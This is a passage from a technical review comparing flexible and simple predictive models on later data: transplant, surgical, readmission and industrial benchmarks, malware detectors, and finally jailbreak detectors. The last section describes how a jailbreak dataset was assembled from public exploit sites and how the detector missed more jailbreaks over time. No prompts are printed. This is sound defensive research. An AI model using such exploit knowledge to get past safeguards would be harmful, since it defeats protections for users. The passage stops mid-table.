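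One explanation is that the KTFS's DIVAT figure of 0.76 was too low by chance. It rests on 182 failures, and its interval extends up to 0.82. In that case, the super learner never had a true lead of 0.07. Another explanation is that the later patients may have been easier to rank. The super learner should then have improved as well, so its fall of 0.03 understates how much it lost. The two explanations have opposite implications for Hand's argument, and the AUROCs alone are not enough to distinguish them.

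### Calibration and Brier scores

The super learner was already poorly calibrated in DIVAT, where it overestimated how many transplants would survive. Drift can't explain this error, because these were held-out patients from the development population. The error is a little surprising, but if every candidate in the library overestimates survival for a group of patients, the super learner's mixture will too.

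The KTFS had a good calibration slope in DIVAT but underestimated transplant survival ten years later. Chatton and colleagues conclude that both approaches are subject to calibration drift and suggest correcting the predicted probabilities using data from recent patients (recalibration).

The companion study compared the adjusted coefficients with the original ones on later patients. Among the French patients, there were 25% fewer failures than the adjusted coefficients predicted and 16% more than the original ones predicted. The calibration slopes were 0.80 and 0.83, so both sets gave somewhat too extreme predictions. Across all 3,144 patients from France, Belgium, Norway and Canada, the adjusted coefficients had an AUROC only 0.01 higher than the original ones. Chatton and colleagues therefore advise doctors to stop using the adjusted set. Both sets belong to the same formula, with the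 same inputs and terms, so the difference in their later calibration comes entirely from how closely the developers tuned the formula to one measure on one dataset. Such tuning can make a simple learner less reliable without making it more flexible.

The super learner and the KTFS had similar Brier scores in both periods. This may be partly because the Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration, so the super learner's overoptimistic probabilities could have offset its better ranking. The outcome is also uncommon, which leaves little room for the scores of two reasonable models to differ. Among French patients, the KTFS's Brier score was 21% to 22% lower than that of a model that gives every patient the same risk. If a tenth of patients had the outcome, that would mean a score of about 0.07 instead of 0.09.

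### A survival forest tested on patients admitted after 2018

A larger study from Beijing gives a very different result. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable predictive model for deterioration of kidney function*, studied 23,014 hospital patients with heart or vascular disease combined with excess weight, metabolic problems or kidney disease. They predicted which patients would need dialysis or a transplant, or permanently lose at least 40% of their kidney function. They compared a random survival forest with two versions of Cox regression. One Cox model selected its variables using significance tests, and the other first used the lasso, a penalty that shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero.

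They split the patients in two ways. The first was a random split, with two-thirds of the patients for training. The second was a temporal split, with 12,054 patients admitted up to the end of 2018 for training and 10,960 admitted afterwards for testing. These are the AUROCs at twelve months:

| Model | Random split, training | Random split, held out | Temporal split, training | Temporal split, later patients |
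|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.757 | 0.751 | 0.748 | 0.734 |
| Lasso-Cox | 0.896 | 0.852 | 0.811 | 0.807 |
| Survival forest | 0.944 | 0.930 | 0.937 | 0.917 |

AUROC fell by 0.020 for the forest and 0.014 for plain Cox between the earlier and later patients. These drops include optimism because the earlier figures are training scores. The random split helps to estimate that optimism because it has no time gap between training and held-out patients. In that split, AUROC fell by 0.014 for the forest and 0.006 for Cox. Subtracting these losses leaves a drop of about 0.006 for the forest and 0.008 for Cox from moving to later patients.

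The forest beat plain Cox by 0.179 on held-out patients and by 0.183 on later patients, so it kept all of its lead. This comparison is approximate, because the two splits used different training sets and the held-out patients in the random split came from all eleven years. However, with so many patients and such a large lead, neither problem is likely to hide a collapse like the one that may have happened in the transplant study.

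It is less clear whether the forest's lead came from its flexibility, because the models had different inputs. The forest used eight variables, including creatinine and NT-proBNP, a substance that the heart releases under strain. NT-proBNP ranked second in importance, and neither Cox model included it or creatinine. A lead that comes from an extra blood test will last as long as the test remains informative, whichever kind of learner uses it. Isolating the effect of flexibility would require giving all the models the same eight variables.

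The Cox results are also hard to explain. Plain Cox trailed lasso-Cox by 0.07 on later patients and by 0.10 on held-out ones. It was already far behind in training, where an overfitted model would have done well, so overfitting, the usual reason an unpenalized model loses to a penalized one, doesn't explain the gap. Neither does the choice of variables, since Wang and colleagues list 15 for each model and 13 of them are the same. The training AUROC of lasso-Cox was also 0.896 in one split and 0.811 in the other, although the two training sets overlap heavily. The forest's lead does persist, but its size is doubtful because the baselines are so unstable.

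The models used some information from the later period. Wang and colleagues chose the variables using the training patients from the random split, and they describe no new selection for the temporal split. If they kept the same variables, roughly two-thirds of the later patients had already influenced the choice. Follow-up of the earlier patients also continued past 2018, so the models were trained on some outcomes that were not yet known when the later period began. Both problems would inflate the later scores, and the forest's scores may be inflated more because its variables were chosen to maximize the AUROC.

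### A lead that disappeared without any gap in time

A study of a rare lung cancer shows how easily one could mistake optimism for drift. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of lung papillary adenocarcinoma-specific survival using ensemble machine learning models*, took 3,615 patients diagnosed between 2004 and 2018 from a US cancer registry. They compared Cox regression with three ensembles, including extra survival trees, which grow many decision trees using partly random splits. The table gives the average AUROC over follow-up:

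| Model | Training (2,530 patients) | Validation (1,085 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra survival trees | 0.935 | 0.821 |
| Random survival forest | 0.886 | 0.825 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.849 | 0.827 |
| Cox | 0.843 | 0.830 |

The extra trees led Cox by 0.092 in training but trailed it by 0.009 in validation, and the order of the four models reversed completely. Xia and colleagues had split the patients at random, so both groups came from the same years, and the whole loss came from optimism in the training results. If the validation patients had been the most recent ones, the same loss would have looked like a flexible learner's failure to cope with change.

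The same reversal would probably have appeared in a temporal split. The transplant study's internal validation makes this explanation less likely for why the super learner lost its lead.

Xia and colleagues suggest that the ensembles had no advantage because there were few predictors and many were roughly linearly related to survival. How they prepared the data may also have contributed. They divided age into two groups, under 79 and 79 or over, and tumor size into three ranges plus a group for unknown sizes. This removed most of the curved relationships a flexible learner could have found in those variables.

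They did find that the random forest and gradient boosting predicted survival beyond ten years better than Cox regression, but the ten years refer to time since diagnosis, not calendar time.

### How often flexible models beat Cox regression at all

In the broadest comparison so far, flexible survival models usually had no advantage over Cox regression, so there was usually none to lose on later patients. Burk, Zobolas and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Neutral Comparison Study of Survival Models on Low-Dimensional Data*, tested 19 models on 34 public datasets, each with at least 100 events and fewer variables than patients. The models included several kinds of random forest and boosting, penalized Cox regression, and a flexible parametric model built from splines (smooth curves made of joined pieces). Burk and colleagues gave each method a tuning budget proportional to its number of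 settings and invited the software's maintainers to comment on the setup.

They scored the models mainly by the C-index and an integrated Brier score. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the patient with the higher predicted risk has the event first. No model was significantly better than Cox regression on either measure. A few had better average ranks, including a boosted Cox model on both measures and, on the Brier score, a forest whose branches split on weighted sums of variables. One of the two penalized Cox models was significantly worse than plain Cox regression on both measures, which makes lasso-Cox's large advantage in the Beijing study look even more unusual.

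Burk and colleagues also found that many machine learning methods that matched Cox regression on ranking did worse than it on a score that included calibration. The super learner in the transplant study showed a similar pattern in DIVAT, where it did better on AUROC but not on Brier score.

The benchmark is a limited guide to the super learner because it didn't include one. Its tests also compared average ranks across all the datasets, so a method could have been clearly better on some of them without being significantly better overall. Burk and colleagues used repeated cross-validation, which mixes patients from different years, so their results measure the advantage on held-out patients but not on later patients.

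Studies of kidney transplants also found that flexible models did little or no better than Cox regression. Bae and Segev (2019), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, predicted the failure of transplanted kidneys and obtained a C-index of 0.648 with Cox regression, 0.651 with gradient boosting and 0.641 with a random forest. For deaths, the figures were 0.697, 0.699 and 0.695 respectively. In a comparison of 8,422 kidney recipients, machine learning models had C-indices between 0.527 and 0.788 in the cohort used to develop them, while iBox, an established Cox-based system, had 0.808 (Renal Interventions, *Machine learning fails to outperform traditional models in predicting long-term allograft outcomes*). A systematic review, *The comparative performance of models predicting patient* (2025), found no significant evidence that other models predict survival after kidney transplants better than Cox regression,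 and judged many of the studies to be at high risk of bias.

Because these results suggest that most true advantages are close to zero, the super learner's unusually large initial lead of 0.07 was likely partly luck. Suppose, for illustration, that true advantages in this field have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03, and that the estimate of 0.07 has a standard error of 0.03. The best guess for the true advantage is then 0.035, half the observed figure. We would therefore expect the lead to halve in a new sample from the same years, even without drift. The rise in the KTFS's AUROC is what we would expect if part of the original gap arose because the KTFS scored low by chance.

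### New populations and longer follow-up

Two other studies resemble temporal tests but measure something different. Pahl, Street and colleagues (2020), in *A predictive model for kidney transplant graft survival using machine learning*, rebuilt an existing Cox-based score, much as the super learner study did. The score was the kidney donor risk index, which measures the quality of donated kidneys, and they trained a random forest on the same 70,242 transplants from 1995 to 2005 that were used to build it. With the type II error rate set at 10% for both models, the forest successfully predicted 2,148 more transplants than the index. Pahl and colleagues followed outcomes for up to 20 years, but only for these same transplants, so the study does not show whether the forest would have kept its lead on kidneys transplanted in 2015.

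El Emam (2026), in *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models*, changed the population instead, starting from PREDICT v3, a Cox-based tool for estimating breast cancer survival. El Emam trained three models on 80% of the patients in a trial that enrolled women from 2003 to 2008: a random survival forest, a boosted model, and a weighted mixture of models similar to a super learner. El Emam also built a fourth model by keeping the form of PREDICT v3 and re-estimating its coefficients on the trial's patients.

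On the remaining patients, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.042 for the original tool and at most 0.007 for the forest, the mixture and the re-estimated Cox model. The AUROC rose from 0.738 to between 0.744 and 0.799. The better calibration carried over to 27,064 women from a US registry, whom the researchers had selected to resemble the trial's participants. It carried over much less well to 3,825 women in another trial, whose ages, tumors and treatments were distributed differently.

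All three groups date from roughly the same years, so this was a change of population, not period. PREDICT v3 was developed on other patients, while the forest was trained on the trial's patients. Much of the improvement in calibration came from using local data, since re-estimating the Cox coefficients improved calibration too. Similarly, in a comparison on later patients, an old Cox score can look worse than a newly trained forest only because it is old. The super learner study avoided this problem by building both models from the same DIVAT patients.

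## Do comparisons in other fields show the same pattern?

The super learner may have lost its lead over the transplant score within ten years, while the survival forest in Beijing kept its lead over Cox regression. Researchers have run similar tests on hospital models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, on company data and on malware detectors. Most of these models, like jailbreak detectors, involve no censoring.

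### Seven models in US veterans' hospitals

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues developed seven models to predict which patients would suffer acute kidney injury in hospital. Some were regressions, and others were flexible learners such as a random forest and a neural network. Davis and colleagues developed the models on patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions over the next nine years, up to 2012.

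The models continued to rank patients about equally well, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75 that *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes as fairly stable. But every model increasingly overestimated the risk. The share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, so a model whose average prediction stayed at 7.7% would have ended up predicting 24% more injuries than occurred. The patients also became older, more often had a history of cancer or diabetes, and took more of various medications.

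A second study, *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (2018), repeated the comparison for deaths within 30 days, with models developed on 2006 admissions and tested on those from 2007 to 2013. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* covers both outcomes. For each, discrimination held up and calibration got worse, but more slowly for the random forests and neural networks than for the regressions. Any advantage the flexible models had in ranking patients should therefore have roughly held, and their calibration improved relative to that of the regressions. Hand's argument implies the opposite.

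For deaths, however, one logistic regression drifted about as little as the random forest. It had a penalty on the squared size of its coefficients but the same restricted form as plain logistic regression, so flexibility can't explain its resistance to drift. This result fits better with Friedman's view that regularization matters more than whether a method is linear.

The kind of drift also differed between the two outcomes. The kidney injury models diverged while the relation between predictors and outcome was changing (concept shift). For deaths, the forest, the neural network and the penalized regression were less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients (covariate shift). The penalty may have helped because a model with smaller coefficients changes its predictions less when the patients change. Overprediction grew in all of the models, flexible or not, as event rates fell.

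### What recalibration can repair

Much of this damage is cheap to fix. Recalibration leaves the model as it is and adjusts its predicted probabilities to match recent outcomes. A common version fits two numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The number a moves every prediction up or down, and b pulls the predictions together or spreads them apart. b is the calibration slope, so it is below 1 when the predictions are too extreme. If only the frequency of kidney injury had changed in the veterans' hospitals, b would be 1 and a would be −0.23, which multiplies everyone's odds by 0.79. A predicted risk of 20% would become 16.5%.

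*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* used this two-number version, also known as Platt scaling, because it suits small datasets. The alternatives it lists are temperature scaling, which fits only one number, and isotonic regression, which replaces the straight line with any curve that never falls.

Platt scaling keeps every patient in the same order as long as b is positive, so it cannot change the AUROC. Recalibration will not restore a flexible learner's lost advantage in ranking. But if a simple learner performs worse only because its probabilities have drifted, recalibrating it on a few months of recent outcomes may be enough to close the gap. The slower drift of the forests in the veterans' hospitals is therefore most useful where no one collects new outcomes or they arrive late.

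A one-time correction also becomes outdated. EuroSCORE, an older formula for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, predicted an average risk of 5.6% for British and Irish patients in 2001, when 4.1% died. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. Van Calster and colleagues, who cite these figures, note that the formula's AUROC showed no systematic decline. If hospitals had corrected the formula in 2001 by multiplying everyone's odds by 0.72, it would still have predicted about 5.6% in 2011, twice the actual rate. The formula assigned later patients a higher risk, while better anesthesia and surgical care were probably making operations safer.

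Recalibration also can't correct errors that go in opposite directions for patients with the same predicted risk. If a model overestimates the risk of one operation and underestimates the risk of another, lowering all the predictions makes the second error worse. Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. If doctors act on a high predicted risk and prevent some of the deaths, the model will appear to overpredict. Recalibrating it on those outcomes will then lower the predicted risk of the patients who most need treatment.

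### Heart surgery in the United Kingdom

Two studies of UK heart surgery are closer to the comparison between the company's two jailbreak detectors, because they report scores for a flexible and a simple learner trained on the same patients with the same inputs. Sinha, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery*, used records of 227,087 adults, of whom 6,258 died. They trained five models on operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on operations from January 2017 to March 2019. Every model used the 18 variables in EuroSCORE II, a logistic regression that succeeded EuroSCORE. The five included a new logistic regression and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

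The table gives results for four of the new models and EuroSCORE II. The scores for 2012–2016 come from cross-validation, so they correspond to the held-out row in the jailbreak example. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across groups of patients with similar predictions.

| Model | AUROC, 2012–2016 | AUROC, 2017–2019 | Calibration error, 2012–2016 | Calibration error, 2017–2019 |
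|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.826 | 0.834 | 0.0032 | 0.0039 |
| Random forest | 0.824 | 0.834 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Neural network | 0.817 | 0.820 | 0.0021 | 0.0019 |
| New logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.822 | 0.0017 | 0.0023 |
| EuroSCORE II | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.0039 | 0.0052 |

XGBoost's lead over the new logistic regression grew by half, from 0.008 on held-out patients to 0.012 on later ones. The random forest's lead doubled from 0.006 to 0.012. The neural network was slightly behind the regression in both periods.

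On later patients, XGBoost beat EuroSCORE II by 0.016. Sinha and colleagues also refitted a logistic regression to the same variables, and it closed a quarter of that gap, so that part of XGBoost's advantage came from newer, local data rather than from flexibility.

Every model had a higher AUROC on the later patients than on the earlier ones. EuroSCORE II improved by 0.004 without being refitted, so the later patients were probably a little easier to rank. Van Calster and colleagues explain that when patients are more alike, their predicted risks are closer together and harder to separate, while a more varied group is easier to rank. A change in one model's AUROC may therefore be due entirely to differences between the groups of patients.

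The growth in XGBoost's lead may be noise. Most of the published 95% intervals for the AUROCs are less than 0.002 wide, but they appear to describe the average over a thousand resamples of the data, not how much the score would vary with a new group of patients. If the death rate was the same in both periods, about 1,900 of the later patients died, which implies a standard error of about 0.006 for each AUROC. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the change in the lead is 0.004 ± 0.006. That range includes no growth, but it would be surprising if the lead had shrunk by more than about a quarter.

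Logistic regression had the lower calibration error in both periods. Its error rose by 0.0006, compared with 0.0007 for XGBoost and 0.0003 for the random forest. The UK test did not show the clear difference between regressions and flexible models that Davis and colleagues found, but it covered just over two years instead of nine. Calibration also varied much more between hospitals than between models within a hospital, which Sinha and colleagues take to mean that the 18 variables leave out local factors. A more flexible learner cannot make up for that missing information.

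The models did get worse within the test period. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* (Dong, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tracked the same kinds of model on the same patients month by month. It scored them by the geometric mean of five measures: the AUROC, a measure based on calibration error, another based on the Brier score, a measure of clinical benefit, and the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and precision, which is the share of flagged patients who died. A 10% fall in any one of the five measures lowers the combined score by about 2%.

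Whether XGBoost kept its lead over logistic regression depends on how the scores are compared. Its lead on the combined score fell by 60%, from 0.0138 in the first three months of 2017 to 0.0055 in the first three months of 2019. But Dong and colleagues also fitted straight lines to the scores for all 27 months, and on those lines the combined score fell by 0.00072 a month for XGBoost and 0.00070 for logistic regression. At those rates, a lead of 0.013 would shrink by less than 0.001 over the whole period. On AUROC alone, the fitted lead grew from 0.012 to about 0.019 because logistic regression declined faster.

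The comparison of two quarters is weaker evidence than the trends, which use all of the data and suggest that XGBoost's advantage held. A typical quarter had about 7,800 patients and a little over 200 deaths, and F1 can change a lot with that few deaths. Dong and colleagues report very small p-values for the changes between the two quarters, but they calculated these p-values from 1,000 resamples of the same patients. Taking more resamples makes such p-values smaller without adding information about other patients.

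### Readmissions in Japan

In *Comparison of machine-learning and logistic regression models*, Iwagami, Inokuchi and colleagues (2024) also tested models on later data. They used records from 38 Japanese hospitals to predict which patients would have an unplanned readmission within 30 days. They developed the models on 339,513 discharges from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on 118,074 discharges from 2018. The simple learner was logistic regression with a lasso penalty.

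Iwagami and colleagues expected the flexible models to gain more from extra inputs. They therefore repeated the comparison with six sets of variables, from 102 to 1,543. These are the AUROCs on the 2018 discharges for the smallest and largest sets:

| Model | 102 variables | 1,543 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.740 | 0.764 |
| Random forest | 0.734 | 0.751 |
| Lasso logistic regression | 0.720 | 0.755 |
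| Deep neural network | 0.664 | 0.720 |

The boosted trees' lead over logistic regression fell from 0.020 to 0.009 as the number of variables grew. Almost all of the added variables recorded whether a patient had a particular diagnosis, operation or drug. A yes-or-no variable cannot have a nonlinear effect on its own, so the trees could gain from these variables only through interactions. The added variables may also have given the regression information that the trees had already extracted from combinations of the first 102. The random forest did worse than the regression with the full set, and the deep network did worst with every set.

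Each model was better calibrated in one respect. The boosted trees' average prediction was closer to the actual readmission rate, which had fallen from 6.8% to 6.4%. But logistic regression had a calibration slope closer to 1, so the spread of its predictions was more accurate. Recalibration could correct either problem.

Boosted trees had a small advantage on later patients, but the study can't show whether that advantage had shrunk, because Iwagami and colleagues do not compare it with the advantage on held-out patients from 2015 to 2017. The trees' worse slope could come from drift or from overfitting already present in 2017. The super learner's calibration in the transplant study was similarly hard to interpret until Chatton and colleagues' internal validation showed that it had been poor from the start.

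### Eight industrial datasets

Hospital models usually have a few dozen inputs at most, and the populations change slowly. Companies often work with hundreds of inputs, under conditions that change from month to month. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to test models under these conditions.

They first examined 100 datasets that researchers commonly use to compare methods for tabular data. In 53 of them, the data could have drifted during collection, but only 15 had the dates needed for a temporal split. Another 11 leaked information about the test answers into training. Such benchmarks therefore mostly measure a flexible learner's advantage on held-out data from the same period.

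TabReD has eight datasets, four from public competitions and four from a large technology company. All eight include dates, and the median number of inputs is 261. For the main comparison, Rubachev and colleagues split each dataset by time into three parts, then trained on the earliest, chose each model's settings on the next, and tested on the latest. They repeated each test with 15 random seeds, which control the random choices made in training.

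The table compares three of the models on the latest data. The first three datasets have yes-or-no outcomes and are scored by AUROC, where higher is better. The other five have numeric outcomes and are scored by the square root of the average squared error, where lower is better.

| What the model predicts | Linear | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of an insurance plan | 0.929 | 0.957 | 0.960 |
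| Use of a shopping offer | 0.567 | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| Default on a loan | 0.817 | 0.827 | 0.867 |
| House price | 0.251 | 0.264 | 0.242 |
| Restaurant cooking time | 0.4882 | 0.4884 | 0.4823 |
| Grocery delivery time | 0.558 | 0.596 | 0.547 |
| Driving time | 0.171 | 0.165 | 0.162 |
| Temperature | 1.768 | 1.584 | 1.467 |

XGBoost beat the linear model on all eight datasets. Its average rank among all the methods was 2.9, where 1 is best, compared with 8.8 for the linear model. XGBoost's error was 17% lower than the linear model's for temperature but only about 1% lower for cooking time. The random forest, which is also flexible, did worse than the linear model on three of the datasets.

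These are the clearest cases so far of a flexible learner staying well ahead on later data. XGBoost's largest AUROC lead was on loan defaults, even though Gayler expected interactions between inputs to be less stable than main effects in credit scoring, and Hand expected much the same of fine details. However, the main comparison has no held-out scores from the earlier period, so XGBoost may have been even further ahead then.

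In a separate experiment, Rubachev and colleagues measured the effect of time directly. For each dataset, they made three temporal splits by sliding a window along the data. They also made three random splits with training, validation and test sets of the same sizes, so that the amount of data could not explain any difference in the results. They compared XGBoost with three neural networks and averaged the results over the splits and the 15 seeds.

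XGBoost's lead over the neural networks was smaller in the temporal splits than in the random ones on six of the eight datasets. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that boosted trees may be less robust to drift or better at exploiting the random splits. In a random split, some training cases come from the same days as the test cases, so a model can use patterns that hold only for those days, such as slow deliveries across a city during a storm. A company forecasting next month's deliveries won't have training cases from the days it is predicting, so any part of the lead that came from these patterns would not help it.

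Rubachev and colleagues left the linear model out of this experiment, and the neural networks, like XGBoost, are flexible learners. The experiment therefore shows that one flexible learner can lose part of its lead over another. Measuring how much of XGBoost's advantage over the linear model remains would require running the linear model on the same random and temporal splits.

### How developers choose the validation period

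Part of the loss in a temporal test can come from how developers use the older data. Neural networks need a validation set, which developers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. In TabReD, this set is the most recent data before the test period, which seems sensible because it imitates predicting the future.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that dividing the earlier data by time between training and validation often makes models worse. They changed only this division and kept TabReD's later test data the same. When they divided the earlier data at random, the models did better on the later data, and their ranking was closer to the one researchers usually find with random splits. Methods that base each prediction on the most similar training cases improved most.

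One reason is what Cai and Ye call training lag. Suppose the company has labeled prompts from January to June and wants a detector for October. If it reserves May and June for validation, the newest training prompts are from April. If it picks the validation prompts at random, most of the May and June prompts go into training. To isolate this effect, Cai and Ye compared models with the same validation and test sets but different gaps between training and testing. Models trained on more recent data did better around the start of the test period. A second reason is that the validation data may differ from the training data less than the test data do, or in a different way. In that case, the settings that work best on the validation data are not the best for the test data.

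This complicates the debate between Friedman and Hand over regularization. Both accepted that ordinary cross-validation regularizes too little when the population is about to change. Validating on the newest data might correct this, because it should favor settings that still work after some drift. On the TabReD data, any such benefit seems to have been smaller than the benefit of training on the newest cases.

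The choice of validation data also affects how to interpret a flexible learner's loss. A linear model with few settings can train on nearly all the data up to the cutoff. If a neural network has to hold out the last two months for validation, it will look less robust partly because its training data are older. A fair comparison would give both learners the same recent cases. Random validation produced less stable results from one run to the next, so Cai and Ye propose a different temporal split that keeps the newest cases for training. It performed about as well as the random split, with more stable results.

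None of this is an argument for random test sets. Cai and Ye always tested on data from after the cutoff.

### Malware detectors

Patients do not try to get around a risk score, but people who write malware do try to get around detectors. In this respect malware is the closest of these fields to jailbreaks. It also has rules for testing over time, which Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) set out in *TESSERACT*, using Android apps:

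1. Every app in the training set must be older than every app in the test set.
2. Within each test period, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same dates. If the malware dates from 2014 and the harmless apps from 2016, a detector can score well by recognizing features that Android introduced in between.
3. The share of malware in the test set must be realistic.

The third rule matters because a test set with too much malware can inflate precision and make a detector look much better than it would be in use. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If half of the test apps are malware, 95% of its alarms are correct and its F1 score is 0.92. If a tenth are malware, only 67% of the same detector's alarms are correct and its F1 score is 0.77.

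Pendlebury and colleagues also proposed a single number for performance over a series of test periods, called area under time. If f(k) is the score in period k and there are N periods, it is

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × the sum of [f(k) + f(k+1)]/2 for k from 1 to N − 1

Area under time is the area under the line that joins the monthly scores, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1. Suppose a flexible detector has monthly F1 scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40. The averages of neighboring months are 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50, so its area under time is 0.65. A simple detector with scores of 0.70, 0.66, 0.64 and 0.60 also gets 0.65, even though the flexible detector is well ahead in the first month and well behind in the last. Readers need the monthly scores to see whether an advantage has disappeared.

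Two malware detectors, DREBIN and DeepDrebin, are well suited to comparing simple and flexible learners. DREBIN is a linear classifier that uses thousands of yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests and the functions it calls. DeepDrebin feeds the same kinds of features into a neural network. Because the inputs match, a difference in their performance cannot come from extra information, as it might have in the Beijing study.

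Comparing two such detectors fairly requires more than one temporal split. In an invented example, a linear detector and a deep detector are each tested on several splits. The linear detector averages an F1 score of 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the deep detector averages 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10.

With spreads this large, a single split can rank the two detectors wrongly. A detector may do well on one split because the test period happened to contain few new kinds of malware, and badly on another because a new family appeared in the first month, an effect known as temporal luck. If the scores are roughly normal and the two detectors' scores are independent, the deep detector would score higher on about 43% of splits despite its lower average. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be about 41%.

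Even the difference in averages would be weak evidence that the linear detector is better. With a correlation of 0.5, a gap of 0.02 would reach twice its standard error only after about 75 independent splits. Splits of the same dataset usually share many apps, so they are far from independent.

The difference in spread may matter more to a company that installs one detector and keeps it for a year. On a split one standard deviation worse than average, the linear detector in this example would score 0.66 and the deep one 0.60.

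## Do jailbreak detectors built on one period overstate how well they will do later?

The best public evidence suggests they do. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of prompts, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They also trained a flexible learner and a simple one on the same month and tested both on later prompts, which is close to the test the company with two detectors needs.

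### Ten months of jailbreaks

Chatbot providers keep their traffic private, so Piet and colleagues assembled a substitute dataset from public sources. It contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated February to December 2023.

Some 3,000 of the jailbreaks use exploits from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted exploits and voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered 76 suitable exploits and their voting histories from 188 copies of the site's data kept by the Internet Archive. They simulated attackers choosing among these exploits ten times a day. About half were novices, who chose exploits in proportion to their net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). The rest were experienced attackers, who chose exploits in proportion to how fast they were gaining votes.

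Suppose three exploits have 600, 300 and 100 net votes and gained 0, 10 and 30 votes today. A novice chooses the third exploit 10% of the time, and an experienced attacker chooses it 75% of the time. If each group produces half of the day's jailbreaks, the third exploit makes up about 43% of them. The first still makes up 30%, although it gained no votes today.

Most of the other 900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from forums such as Reddit and Discord. Its labels were unreliable, so Piet and colleagues kept about a third of the 2,674 distinct prompts marked as jailbreaks. Many of the prompts they dropped were role-play stories that worked for a single request.

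Nearly all of the exploits had a blank for the harmful request. Piet and colleagues filled each blank with a different request, so a detector could not succeed by memorizing the requests. The prompts meant to be harmless came from WildChat, a record of real conversations with a public chatbot. The researchers read the 1,200 of these that had produced a toxic response and found 54 more jailbreaks.

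The study covers only human-written, single-message attacks that work with many payloads. It also assumes that attackers do not adapt to the detector.

### How much the detector lost

The main detector Piet and colleagues tested was a fully fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, an open language model from Meta with about three billion weights. At a setting where it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% in the last month. Both figures come from prompts dated after the training month, so optimism can't explain the rise.

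Averaged over all nine later months, the loss looks smaller. The table compares the detector with versions that the researchers retrained every week, using either true labels or the detector's own:

| Detector | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on true labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

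Piet and colleagues repeated these runs ten times with different random seeds. The margin of error was 2 percentage points for the detector trained once and less than 0.1 for the retrained ones. Detectors built from the same month of prompts can therefore differ noticeably in how well they do on later prompts because of the random seed alone. A company that trains one detector and keeps it runs some risk, without seeing it, of getting one that does worse later.

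Piet and colleagues assume that the correct label for a given prompt never changes, which rules out concept shift. The drift in their data therefore comes entirely from changes in which prompts arrive and how often, and such drift can favor either the flexible or the simple learner.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Retraining on true labels would require people to label every prompt, which is too expensive at scale. Piet and colleagues therefore tried self-training, which needs human labels only at the start:

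1. Train the detector on the first month of prompts, with human labels.
2. At the end of each week, use the current detector to label that week's prompts.
3. Add these prompts to the training set as if the labels were correct, and retrain on everything collected so far.

Training the detector on its own labels worked as well as training it on true labels because the exploits changed slowly. Most new exploits resembled old ones closely enough for the detector to label them correctly, and training on them prepared it for the next small change.

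The weakness is that a jailbreak the detector misses enters the training set as a harmless prompt. The next version then learns to let similar prompts through. When the researchers started from one week of human labels instead of a month, self-training did much worse. These are the shares of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 0.3%:

| Retraining | True labels | Own labels |
|---|---|---|
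| Every week | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Every month | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Every two months | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |

Retraining the detector every two months on its own labels did not improve it. At a false positive rate of 1%, even weekly self-training from this starting point caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% without any retraining.

Piet and colleagues also tried to reduce computing by retraining on only the half of the data about which the detector was least certain, again starting from a full month of human labels. The share of jailbreaks caught fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, about the same as without retraining. The detector's own labels are presumably wrong most often on the uncertain prompts, so keeping only those prompts leaves a training set with a higher proportion of mistakes.

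### Did the flexible detector age better?

To see whether cheaper models would do, Piet and colleagues repeated the main experiment with two alternatives. One left the weights of the 3B model frozen and trained only a classification head on top, which in such models is normally a single linear layer. This is the company's second detector in all but name. The other was TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size, with all of its weights fine-tuned. These are the shares of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 1%:

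| Training | Fully tuned 3B model | Head on the frozen 3B model | Fully tuned TinyLlama | Advantage of full tuning over the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on the first month | 98.0% | 96.4% | 93.5% | 1.6 points |
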